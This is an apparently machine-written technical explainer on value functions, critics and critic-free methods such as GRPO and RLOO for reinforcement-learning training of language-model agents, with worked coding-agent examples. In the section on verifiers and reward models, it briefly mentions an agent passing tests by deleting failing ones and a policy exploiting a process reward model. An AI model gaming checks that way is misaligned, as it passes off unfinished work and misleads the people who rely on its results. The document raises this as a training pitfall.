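# Value functions in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

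## Reward, value and advantage in an agent's run

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web, and reading what comes back before choosing the next step. The score usually arrives only when the task is over. A value function gives the reward that the agent can still expect at any point in the task, so a rise or fall in value between two points is a sign of whether the step between them helped.

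Estimating a value function usually means training a second model alongside the agent. This second model is often a large language model too, and its estimates can be wrong. Much of the recent work on language models omits it and gives every part of an attempt the same final score. Judging whether that is a good choice for agents, whose attempts are long and contain many separate decisions, requires a few definitions that are older than language models.

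### Policies, turns and episodes

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The state is the input the policy has when it chooses, and the action is what it chooses. What counts as one action depends on the task, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes two conventions. For a model that writes a single answer, an action is one token, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. For an agent, an action is a complete message or tool call. That action and the environment's response to it form a turn, and the whole run from the prompt to the final score is an episode, or rollout.

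The two conventions also differ in how the next state is determined. When a model only writes text, the next state is the old text plus one token, so the transition is deterministic. After a tool call, the next state depends on a web server, a test suite or a file that the agent has never read, and the agent sees only part of that state. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on text-based household and science tasks. The state is the content of the agent's prompt: the goal, the last five observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the available actions or objects. It does not include the simulator's own record of the world.

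Agents' episodes are also much longer. Zhang puts a single reasoning answer at roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens, and an agent's episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, routinely reaching 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in total. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

An agent's run often earns only an outcome reward, which is one score for the finished episode, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure. The return from a given point is the sum of all rewards from there to the end. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one. With γ = 1 and one reward at the end, the return is the same from every point in the episode, which makes it hard to work out which actions caused the result. This is the problem of credit assignment. In an example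 from Gao and colleagues, an agent has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. It finds the plate and picks it up, but puts it away dirty. The whole attempt scores 0, including the two steps that were right.

### Value, advantage and a coding agent

Three quantities make the problem precise:

V(s) = the expected return from state s if the current policy carries on

Q(s, a) = the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the current policy carries on after that

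A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the state value, Q the action value and A the advantage. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than what the policy would do on average in that state. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. When the only reward is a final 0 or 1 and γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of success. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same identity for plain text, where the reward is 1 if the finished text contains a correct answer and every earlier token has a reward of 0.

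For example, a coding agent might start fixing a bug with a 0.5 chance of success. Opening the right file raises the chance to 0.7, and a wrong edit then lowers it to 0.2. Noticing and repairing the mistake raises it to 0.8. The agent then runs the tests, and they pass.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change | One score for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
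| Makes a wrong edit | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Notices and repairs the edit | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Runs the tests, which pass | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The four changes sum to +0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. The intermediate values cancel, whatever they are, because each is added once and subtracted once. The last column shows the credit each step gets when there is no separate value for each step. The developer subtracts the starting value from the final reward and gives every step the result, so the wrong edit gets as much credit as the repair.

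A derivation in *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives a second way to interpret these numbers. By Bayes' rule, an action multiplies the odds of success by the rate at which the policy takes it in episodes that go on to succeed, divided by the rate in episodes that go on to fail. The wrong edit lowers the odds of success from 7:3 to 1:4. The ratio is therefore about 0.11, so this edit is roughly nine times as common among failures as among successes. An action that is equally common in both leaves the value unchanged, however much text it produces.

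The changes in value in the table equal the advantages of the agent's actions only if each action determines the next state. This is true when a model adds tokens to a text, but not when an agent runs a test suite. Suppose the agent always runs the tests once it believes it has finished. Running them is then its average behaviour at that point, so the action's advantage is zero and the final +0.2 comes entirely from the tests turning out well. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) prove more generally that the return equals the starting value, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, plus a term for each response of the environment that was better or worse than expected. They call the agent's part skill and the environment's part luck, and compare luck to a lottery draw that makes one of two equally sensible ticket buyers rich.

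For agents with tools, a single change in value is therefore a noisy estimate of the advantage that is correct on average over the environment's possible responses. The luck term also causes problems for simpler methods. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), which analyses training by imitation of successful episodes, warns that choosing episodes by their success favours lucky outcomes as well as good actions, and that a policy trained to copy the actions cannot reproduce the luck.

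Gao and colleagues tested the definition almost directly. At each step of ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, their agent sampled four candidate actions. It tried each distinct candidate for one step in a copy of the game, then carried out the one whose next state had the highest value according to a critic, a model trained to predict values. The agent succeeded in 70.4% of games, against 56.9% when it followed a majority vote among the four. A control that departed from the vote only when a candidate immediately finished the task reached 59.5%, so most of the gain came from values in the middle of episodes, where there was no reward. Few real environments let an agent try every option in a copy first, but the result is fairly clear evidence that changes in value carry usable information about single steps.

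### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training has to turn these numbers into changes in the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models after their initial pretraining, reduces the whole family of methods to one expression:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

In this policy gradient, θ stands for the parameters of the policy π, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in state s, and Ψ measures how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative, and the magnitude of Ψ scales the change.

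Most of the disagreement about value functions is a disagreement about what to use for Ψ. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, lists the candidates: the return of the whole episode, the return from the action onward, either Q or A, or the return from the action onward minus a baseline. A baseline is any number b(s) that may depend on the state but not on the action. All these choices give the same update on average. For the baseline the proof takes two lines, and it uses only the facts that ∇ log π = ∇π / π and that probabilities sum to 1:

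Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s)

= b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The condition on the action matters in the first line. If b depended on a, it could not move outside the sum.

A baseline changes the noise in the policy updates. Suppose an agent picks one of two commands with equal probability, and episodes succeed 90% of the time after the first command and 70% of the time after the second. With the raw reward as Ψ, every success makes the command the agent tried more likely, and successes are common after both. The policy comes to favor the better command only because that command is reinforced somewhat more often. Subtracting the state's value, 0.8, makes a success count as +0.2 and a failure as −0.8. For a policy with one adjustable parameter governing this choice, the average update stays the same, but its variance falls by a factor of about five, so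 the developer needs about a fifth as many episodes for an equally precise estimate.

Giving the wrong edit +0.5 is an error in that one episode, but the agent repairs the edit and succeeds only one time in five. The other four times, the episode fails and the score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The wrong edit's average score is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, so training with one score per episode does eventually discourage it. The true advantage is −0.5. The gap of 0.2 is the difference between the value at the start and the value just before the edit. This gap is the same for every action the agent could have taken at that moment, so by the proof above it does not affect the average update.

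A single score for the whole episode pushes the policy in the right direction when averaged over enough episodes. GRPO, the best-known method of this kind, estimates its baseline from several attempts at the same task. The main argument for a value function at every step is that it reduces noise, which gets worse as episodes grow longer. In Zhang's illustration, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, and it can take a great many episodes before chance variation separates the mistake from the correct actions.

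The proof holds even when the baseline b(s) is badly inaccurate, which leaves more noise but does not shift the average. It does not hold when a critic's prediction replaces the observed reward, as happens in the changes in the table. The −0.5 for the wrong edit is based on the critic's value of 0.2 and does not depend on how the episode ended. If that value had been 0.9, training would have encouraged the mistake. GAE, the usual formula for computing advantages from a critic, has a setting that controls how much to rely on such predictions.

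### A value belongs to one policy

V(s) depends on the policy as well as the state, because its definition assumes that the current policy carries on from s. A half-finished repair may be worth 0.8 to an agent that knows the programming language well and 0.3 to one that does not, even though the files are identical.

Some researchers have suggested that this dependence can be relaxed for language models, because the text so far already shows how capable its writer is. *$V_0$* (2026) gives a counterexample in which two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, begin the same mathematics problem with equivalent, correct openings. The larger model then solves it geometrically. The smaller one cannot determine whether a point lies inside or outside a figure, ends up with a trigonometric function that is hard to minimise, and gets the answer wrong. An estimator that sees only the opening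 may give both the same value. One problem is enough to refute the general claim, though it cannot show how often this happens. Correct openings that look alike are not rare in mathematics or code.

The dependence also holds for a single model during training. Suppose the coding agent, once it has opened the right file, makes the wrong edit a quarter of the time. If it gets better at repairs, so that its chance of success after the wrong edit rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its chance before the edit rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The wrong edit now lowers the chance of success by 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though the task, the files and the reward are the same. A critic that was accurate earlier in training can therefore become inaccurate. For this reason, the value network in OpenAI's tutorial learns alongside the policy.

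### Verifiers, reward models and process reward models

Several other components of a training system also turn text into a number, and writers do not always distinguish them. A verifier is a check with a definite answer, such as a symbolic checker or a suite of unit tests (*Soft-SVeRL*, 2026). A reward model does a similar job where no such check exists. Developers train it on human preferences so that responses people would prefer get higher scores (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). Both normally score finished work, while a process reward model scores the steps along the way.

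| | What it scores | What the number means | Depends on who continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished attempt | Whether it passes a fixed check | No |
| Reward model | A finished answer | How good people would probably find it | No |
| Process reward model | One step | Whether the step is sound | No, if the labels judge the step itself |
| Value function | A point in an unfinished attempt | The reward still to be expected | Yes |

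The first three can all supply the reward. A value function only predicts reward that comes from another source, so its predictions reflect any faults in that source. If an agent can pass the tests by deleting the ones that fail, an accurate value function's estimate will rise when the agent deletes them.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect at scale where a verifier exists, but they do not show which step caused the result. Process rewards, which score individual steps, are denser but harder to collect. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a process reward model is itself a learned model that can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit it for a high score.

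People often confuse process reward models with value functions because both give a number in the middle of an attempt. In the coding example, a process reward model should mark the wrong edit as wrong regardless of which agent made it. The value after that edit is 0.2 for this agent and might be 0.9 for one that always catches its own mistakes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes the same distinction between a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, and a value model, which predicts whether the solution will be correct.

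They also found that the usual way of producing labels blurs this distinction. Human judgments of single steps are expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution several times from a given step (eight times, in the Qwen team's work) and label the step by how many of the endings are correct. Such a label estimates the step's value rather than its correctness, because a capable model can reach the right answer from a wrong step and a weak one can fail from a right step. *SCAN* (2025) likewise objects that a model trained on these labels learns how likely the model that wrote the endings is to reach the right answer.

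Labels from continuations work less well when the job is to find the first wrong step in a solution. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for that task, the Qwen team's model scored 40.1 out of 100 when trained on labels from 860,000 sets of continuations. It scored 46.5 when trained on another language model's judgments of the steps in the same solutions, and 56.5 when trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples. The first two scores are easier to compare, because the human labels covered different solutions. When the job was to pick the best of eight finished answers, labels from continuations did slightly better than human labels, at 65.9% to 64.9%, though a plain majority vote did slightly better than either. These results roughly fit the definitions, since picking a good answer requires a forecast of success and finding an error does not.

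*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that process rewards should measure progress rather than correctness, where progress is the change in the chance of success that a step brings about. It reasons that a model may have to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to a correct answer, so steps shouldn't be scored on mathematical merit. On this view a process reward is an advantage, which the paper computes under a separate "prover" policy instead of the one in training. The prover has to be chosen with care because a strong one succeeds from almost anywhere. Its values stay high even after steps that contribute nothing, so using those values as rewards would reward trivial actions.

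## Training on one score per episode

The replacement for a value function that takes the least compute is the average score of other attempts at the same task. The developer runs the agent several times on one prompt, and a verifier or reward model scores each finished episode. Subtracting the group's average from each score gives a positive number for above-average episodes and a negative number for below-average ones. Every token the agent wrote in an episode gets that episode's number as its advantage, so training makes all the tokens in a good episode more likely and all those in a bad one less likely.

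*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores are spread out. For a group of G episodes, the advantage of every token in episode i is

GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommended an older estimator for language models, the leave-one-out baseline or RLOO. It omits the episode's own reward from the average and does not divide:

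RLOO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| | Every token in a success | Every token in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group average | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |

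A baseline must not depend on the action, and an average that includes the episode's own reward does, so RLOO leaves that reward out. This keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Including it makes very little practical difference. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the full average always gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. In the example, 0.75 is seven eighths of 0.86, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

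Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. A lone success in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each success in a group split four to four gets +1. For rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a task, instead of the average of p itself. A small improvement in p is therefore weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 4.6 for a task the agent solves 5% or 95% of the time and 2 for a task it solves half the time. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 one-parameter policies to represent a language model's behaviour on 6,000 problems. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. This favours dividing when hard tasks matter, though the same multiplier applies to a rare success due mostly to luck.

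GRPO then feeds these advantages into PPO's update rule. For each token, the rule takes ρ, the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the policy that produced the episode, and maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip holds ρ within a band around 1, so making a good token much more likely in a single update does not raise the objective further. DeepSeekMath's version also averages over the tokens of each episode before averaging over the group. As a result, doubling the length of a failed episode halves the penalty on each token.

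### Groups with no signal

If all the episodes in a group get the same score, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group, however much computation it took. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of G episodes will all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that all the episodes in a group of eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

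| Success rate | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 64 | Average number of episodes until both results appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 100 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3 |

The table is symmetric, so a task the agent solves 99% of the time wastes as many groups as one it solves 1% of the time. The last column gives the expected number of attempts at one prompt until the set contains both a success and a failure, using the formula 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). At a success rate of 1% or 99%, this is about 100 attempts, which may be practical for short mathematics answers. At 131,000 tokens an episode, the average in the SWE-bench set-up mentioned earlier, 100 attempts use about 13 million tokens to produce one usable comparison.

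Bay and Yearick estimated how common such groups are, using 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at 64, 17% still would. About 11% of the problems had either no successes or no failures in all 64 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B is now an old, small model. A stronger one would fail fewer of these problems, but it would also solve more of them on every attempt, which gives no signal either. In the simulated training run, the share of groups with no signal rose over time because the policies mastered more of the problems.

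The usual remedy is to filter out uniform groups, in which every episode gets the same score. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full, so each update has the same number of useful prompts. The discarded episodes still cost money, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering also changes what the model learns from. With a fixed group size, hard prompts are almost always discarded, so training concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead spends more attempts on the harder prompts. Neither approach helps with tasks that the agent never solves.

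Equal scores also hide differences between episodes. Suppose an agent fails all eight attempts at a repair. In one, it may have found the bug and then broken something at the last step, while in another it never opened the right file. With a group baseline, both attempts get an advantage of zero. A good value function's estimate would still rise when the agent found the bug and fall when it broke something.

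### How language-model training dropped the critic

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences using PPO with a critic. Lambert recounts that many early projects also used PPO when ChatGPT made this kind of training famous. Ahmadian and colleagues note that this method can require up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference model that keeps the policy from drifting too far.

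"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) questioned whether training needs a critic. People's preferences apply to whole answers, so the paper treated each answer as one action and trained with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model. The paper also tested PPO with four values of λ, which controls how far the advantages rely on the critic's predictions. The final reward fell steadily as the advantages relied more on the critic.

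Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to where training starts. Researchers in other fields adopted critics because policies that start from random parameters produce very noisy updates. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so there is less noise to remove, and the harm from a critic's errors outweighs the benefit of removing it. This explanation applies less well to agents, because they accept that some bias can be worth tolerating to reduce noise when the environment is highly random. Summarizing a text involves no environment, but a coding agent has to work with slow servers and tests that sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

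DeepSeekMath argued against using a critic for mathematics. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. The reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Training with GRPO, which has no critic, and 64 answers per question raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. The answers were short, with a maximum of 1,024 tokens.

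*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) extended GRPO to much longer reasoning, with 16 answers per question and a limit of 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and this result probably did more than any theoretical argument to make GRPO the default. The paper repeats the complaint about the extra computation a critic requires, although carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in its own test. It also argues that critics are harder to use with long reasoning, because the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final answer hard to predict from a partial one.

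That last argument is weakened by the fact that values remain well defined when a model revises its work, although they vary less and are less informative. A value is an average over everything the policy might do next, including its revisions. If the model reliably catches its early mistakes, those mistakes hardly affect the result, so a correct value function should hardly change when they occur. The stronger objection concerns the critics that developers actually had. In *VinePPO* (2024), PPO's value network picked the best of five possible next steps at close to chance level for most of training.

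### The average update and its noise

Training on one score per episode still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, as the example of the wrong edit showed. In Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, each score combines the advantages of all the agent's actions with luck. Averaged over many episodes, the scores for different actions at the same point differ only because of those actions' own advantages.

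In any one episode, however, the other terms are all present. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting noise as the product of two factors. The first is the sum of the ∇ log π terms, one for every token, and its variance grows with the number of tokens, as in a random walk. The second is the single final reward, which is itself uncertain. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same approximately linear growth for agents under its stated assumptions.

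With a perfect value function, longer episodes would not make the update noisier. Each step would be weighted by the change in value, and successive changes are uncorrelated, so on average their squares add up to the variance of the final reward. For a reward of 0 or 1, that variance is at most 0.25, however long the episode is. The coding agent starts with a 0.5 chance of success, so its squared weights would sum to 0.25 per episode on average. With one score for the whole episode, every step has a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, so each step adds 0.25 to the sum. The total is 1 for an episode of four steps and 16 for one of 64, which is 64 times the sum with perfect values. If the ∇ log π terms are of similar size and unrelated to the result, the variance of the update for the 64-step episode is also 64 times as large.

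This is the most a critic could gain, and real episodes are less regular. Zhang warns that length alone doesn't give a universal multiplier, because the variance also depends on the baseline, the kinds of episode the policy produces and how the terms for different actions relate to one another. Tokens that the model is almost certain about add very little noise, because their ∇ log π is close to zero. Most of the noise therefore comes from real choices, and an episode of 131,000 tokens may contain only a few hundred of them. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that rare actions, by contrast, can produce extremely large gradient terms.

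The same paper states that the variance of the final returns after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. An outcome reward of 0 or 1 limits this growth, because its variance never exceeds 0.25. The paper's more useful point here is that a group average estimates the value of the prompt, which becomes a poor baseline once the episodes diverge. After the coding agent's wrong edit, its chance of success is 0.2, but the group baseline is still 0.5.

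Larger groups don't fix this mismatch. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as the group grows, the error of GRPO's gradient approaches that of an ideal estimator with the best baseline for the prompt. It also proves that DeepSeekMath's 64 answers are enough to make the remaining gap negligible. Beyond that size, more episodes still average out some of the noise, but they barely improve the baseline, because it still assigns one number to the whole episode.

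In practice, the noise can ruin a training run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on single-turn mathematics with group-mean baselines. The model improved for hundreds of steps, but then the size of the gradient surged and the scores collapsed. Zhang cites the RAGEN study, in which sparse feedback led agents into repetitive, safe behaviour. Neither study isolates length as the cause.

The gap is clearer on older reinforcement-learning tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free baselines on five standard control problems, with ten runs per configuration. PPO with its critic did substantially better on all but CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. The comparison somewhat favours PPO, which also used a different discount factor and updated after shorter stretches of experience. GRPO also grouped episodes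 that happened to run in parallel, which is less natural than grouping repeated attempts at one prompt, as in language-model training. Even so, the gap is large enough to raise the question of why language models do so well without a critic.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that even without a critic, the backward pass that computes the policy's update carries information about value, specifically the value gradient, ∂V/∂s. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the state would raise the expected return most.

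The argument begins with an idealised agent whose actions are differentiable functions of the state and some outside noise. The next state and the reward are differentiable too. Backpropagating the final return through the whole episode then gives the costate, ∂R/∂s, at each step, which measures how much a small change in the state would have altered that episode's return. Averaged over the noise, the costate equals the value gradient exactly, so the backward pass gives an unbiased sample of that gradient without training a critic.

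GRPO multiplies ∇ log π by a score instead of differentiating through the episode. The paper relates the two methods using a known result. If the policy's action is a predicted centre plus noise of a fixed shape, multiplying ∇ log π by the score and differentiating through the action give the same update on average. Under those conditions, GRPO's update resembles a value-gradient update.

Language models don't meet the conditions, because they pick discrete tokens and a random pick has no derivative. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that gradients can still flow back through attention without passing through the sampled token, because the hidden state at a later token depends directly on the hidden states at earlier ones. This leaves out the part of the gradient that would pass through the sampling step. They bound the missing part by a constant times √(entropy / log of the vocabulary size),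 where entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction, so the bound is small when the prediction is nearly certain.

The conclusion therefore depends on a differentiable episode, additive noise in the actions, low entropy, and updates small enough that PPO's clip has no effect. The experiment is also limited. The researchers trained 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for 10 to 30 GRPO updates to copy a label (A, B, C or D). The reward was the probability the model gave to the right label, which is smooth by design. A score derived from the theory had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the reward gained from training. The paper calls the set-up "controlled and partially toy-like", and the task involves no credit assignment over time because the answer is a single token.

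Its relevance to tool-using agents also seems doubtful. When a coding agent runs a test suite, the result depends on software outside the model, and no gradient flows through it. Attention still links the tokens after the test to those before it, but this link only carries information about how the earlier text affected the agent's later words, not how it affected the tests. The entropy bound is also loosest when the agent is undecided between two commands, which is when credit matters most.

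Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns the average update, which was already correct. Under GRPO, the terms that the backward pass combines all have the same advantage within an episode. In a successful coding episode, the wrong edit and the repair get the same positive weight, and attention has no information to distinguish them. Ahmadian and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that pretraining leaves fewer real choices and so less noise. It accounts for most of the same facts and also fits the results of de Oliveira and colleagues, whose policies had no pretraining.

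### The argument from trial and error

The reasons so far for dropping the critic are that it takes too many resources or works too badly. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system that dropped the value network and used the mean reward of sampled answers as the baseline. This was partly for efficiency, but the paper also hypothesizes that even a perfect critic might harm learning.

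A model partway through a solution may have two possible next steps, one that leads straight to the answer and one that contains an error. A perfect value function gives the erroneous step a lower value, so training discourages it. According to the paper, that step may still be very useful, because a model that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers has practised trial and error. If only the final answer counts, a sequence that recovers gets positive credit for every step, including the mistake. The main aim is a model that can solve new problems, and high accuracy on the training problems is secondary.

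If the critic's values are accurate, the coding agent's wrong edit gets −0.5 and its repair gets +0.6. One score per episode would give the repair +0.5 if the episode succeeded and −0.5 if it later failed for another reason. The critic would still reward the repair after such a failure.

The Kimi argument is partly right, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes gets less practice at fixing them. Suppose, as before, that the agent makes the wrong edit a quarter of the time and repairs a quarter of those edits. Out of 1,000 episodes that reach this point, 250 contain the wrong edit and about 62 contain a repair. If training cuts wrong edits to a tenth of episodes, only about 25 repairs remain to learn from at the same repair rate.

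But training on one score per episode discourages the wrong edit as well, because most episodes that contain it fail.

| Average credit | Wrong edit | Any other edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per episode | −0.30 | +0.37 | 0.67 |
| Accurate value at every step | −0.50 | +0.17 | 0.67 |

The difference determines how strongly training favours one choice over the other, and it is the same in both rows. The Kimi argument holds for episodes in which the agent recovers, but those are a minority here, and the failures outweigh them. If the agent recovered almost every time, a perfect critic would barely penalise the mistake.

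Trial and error also includes deliberate experiments. An agent may make a temporary edit just to see which test breaks, and if the result helps it find the bug, the value goes up. A critic would penalise such an experiment only if the current policy cannot yet use the result. This is perhaps the strongest form of the worry that a critic discourages trial and error, since a value reflects what the agent can do now, not what it could learn to do. A group average has the same limitation because its episodes come from the same policy.

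The remaining difference is in speed and noise. With one score per episode, some batches happen to contain mostly episodes in which the agent recovers from the wrong edit, so training makes that edit more likely. The habit may therefore take longer to disappear, which may give the agent more practice at recovering. That practice could help on unfamiliar problems, but the *Kimi k1.5* paper offers this as a hypothesis. A developer could provide the practice more directly, with or without a critic, by starting some episodes from files that already contain a mistake.

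## Training a critic to predict the final reward

A group average gives one number for a whole episode, so a developer who wants a value at every step usually trains a critic. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical design as a copy of the language model with a scalar value head, an output layer that produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Most critics output this number without first reasoning in text. One pass over a finished episode gives a prediction at every token, and each prediction depends only on the text up to that point.

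The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the critic's starting weights, usually those of the policy or of a reward model.
2. Freeze the policy, let it generate episodes, and train only the critic on them. This step is called value pretraining.
3. Choose the critic's target, which is either the observed final reward or a number that includes the critic's own later predictions.
4. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the target.
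5. Turn the predictions and the observed reward into an advantage for each action, and update the policy.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat with every new batch of episodes, so that the critic keeps up with the changing policy.

### Fitting the predictions

Squared error is a suitable measure because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the targets. Suppose the coding agent makes its wrong edit in 100 episodes and goes on to succeed in 20 of them. After the edit, 20 episodes have a target of 1 and 80 have a target of 0, so the critic minimises the loss by predicting 0.2. Each episode provides only a 0 or a 1, so the critic has to infer the average from many similar situations. In real coding tasks, the same situation rarely occurs twice.

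This makes it hard for the critic to learn differences within an episode, because every token in the episode has the same final reward R as its target. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the loss for one episode splits into two parts, where v̄ is the average of the predictions vₜ:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the episode, so on any single episode, a constant prediction has a lower error than varying predictions with the same mean. In the successful coding episode, the true values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.255, while a constant prediction of 0.55 has an error of about 0.20. Over many episodes, the true values still have the lower error, because most episodes with the wrong edit fail, but a critic with limited data may never learn them.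 When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the critic's predictions barely changed in places where the model's measured chance of success changed sharply.

To fix this, they apply the loss at only three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth near the end of long responses. Compared with using every token, this raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 39.3% and 47.9% respectively. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored only 36.6%, slightly worse than with every token. Random points reduce the number of penalised predictions just as much, so the variance term is at most part of the explanation. Spacing the points out and covering the end of the response seem to matter more.

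The critic can instead be trained on a bootstrapped target, which replaces some or all of the observed reward with the critic's own prediction at a later point. For example, the target after the wrong edit could be the critic's prediction after the agent's next move. This target is less noisy than a reward of 0 or 1, but it includes any error in the later prediction, so the critic learns that error too. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found that a critic could match a bootstrapped target almost perfectly while the policy's training remained unstable.

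Bootstrapping can work better over long stretches of text. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) took partial solutions to 256 problems and generated 16 continuations of each. For each continuation, it recorded the critic's prediction after 10,000 new tokens, or the final reward if the continuation had already ended, and then averaged the 16 values. This average differed from the continuations' mean final reward by 0.065, compared with 0.211 for the critic's direct prediction from the partial solution. The comparison somewhat favors the average, because the average and the mean final reward come from the same continuations. Producing one such target also takes 16 continuations.

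### From prediction errors to advantages

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares two successive predictions:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V is the critic's prediction, which may differ from the true value. V counts as 0 after the episode ends. Language-model training usually sets γ = 1. If the only reward comes at the end, the TD error for every action except the last is the change in the prediction. For the last action, it is the final reward minus the last prediction. With an accurate critic, the coding agent's four TD errors are +0.2, −0.5, +0.6 and +0.2.

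A TD error looks one step ahead. Looking k steps ahead means adding up the rewards over those steps and only then using the critic's prediction. With γ = 1, this k-step estimate of the advantage is

Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + … + δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

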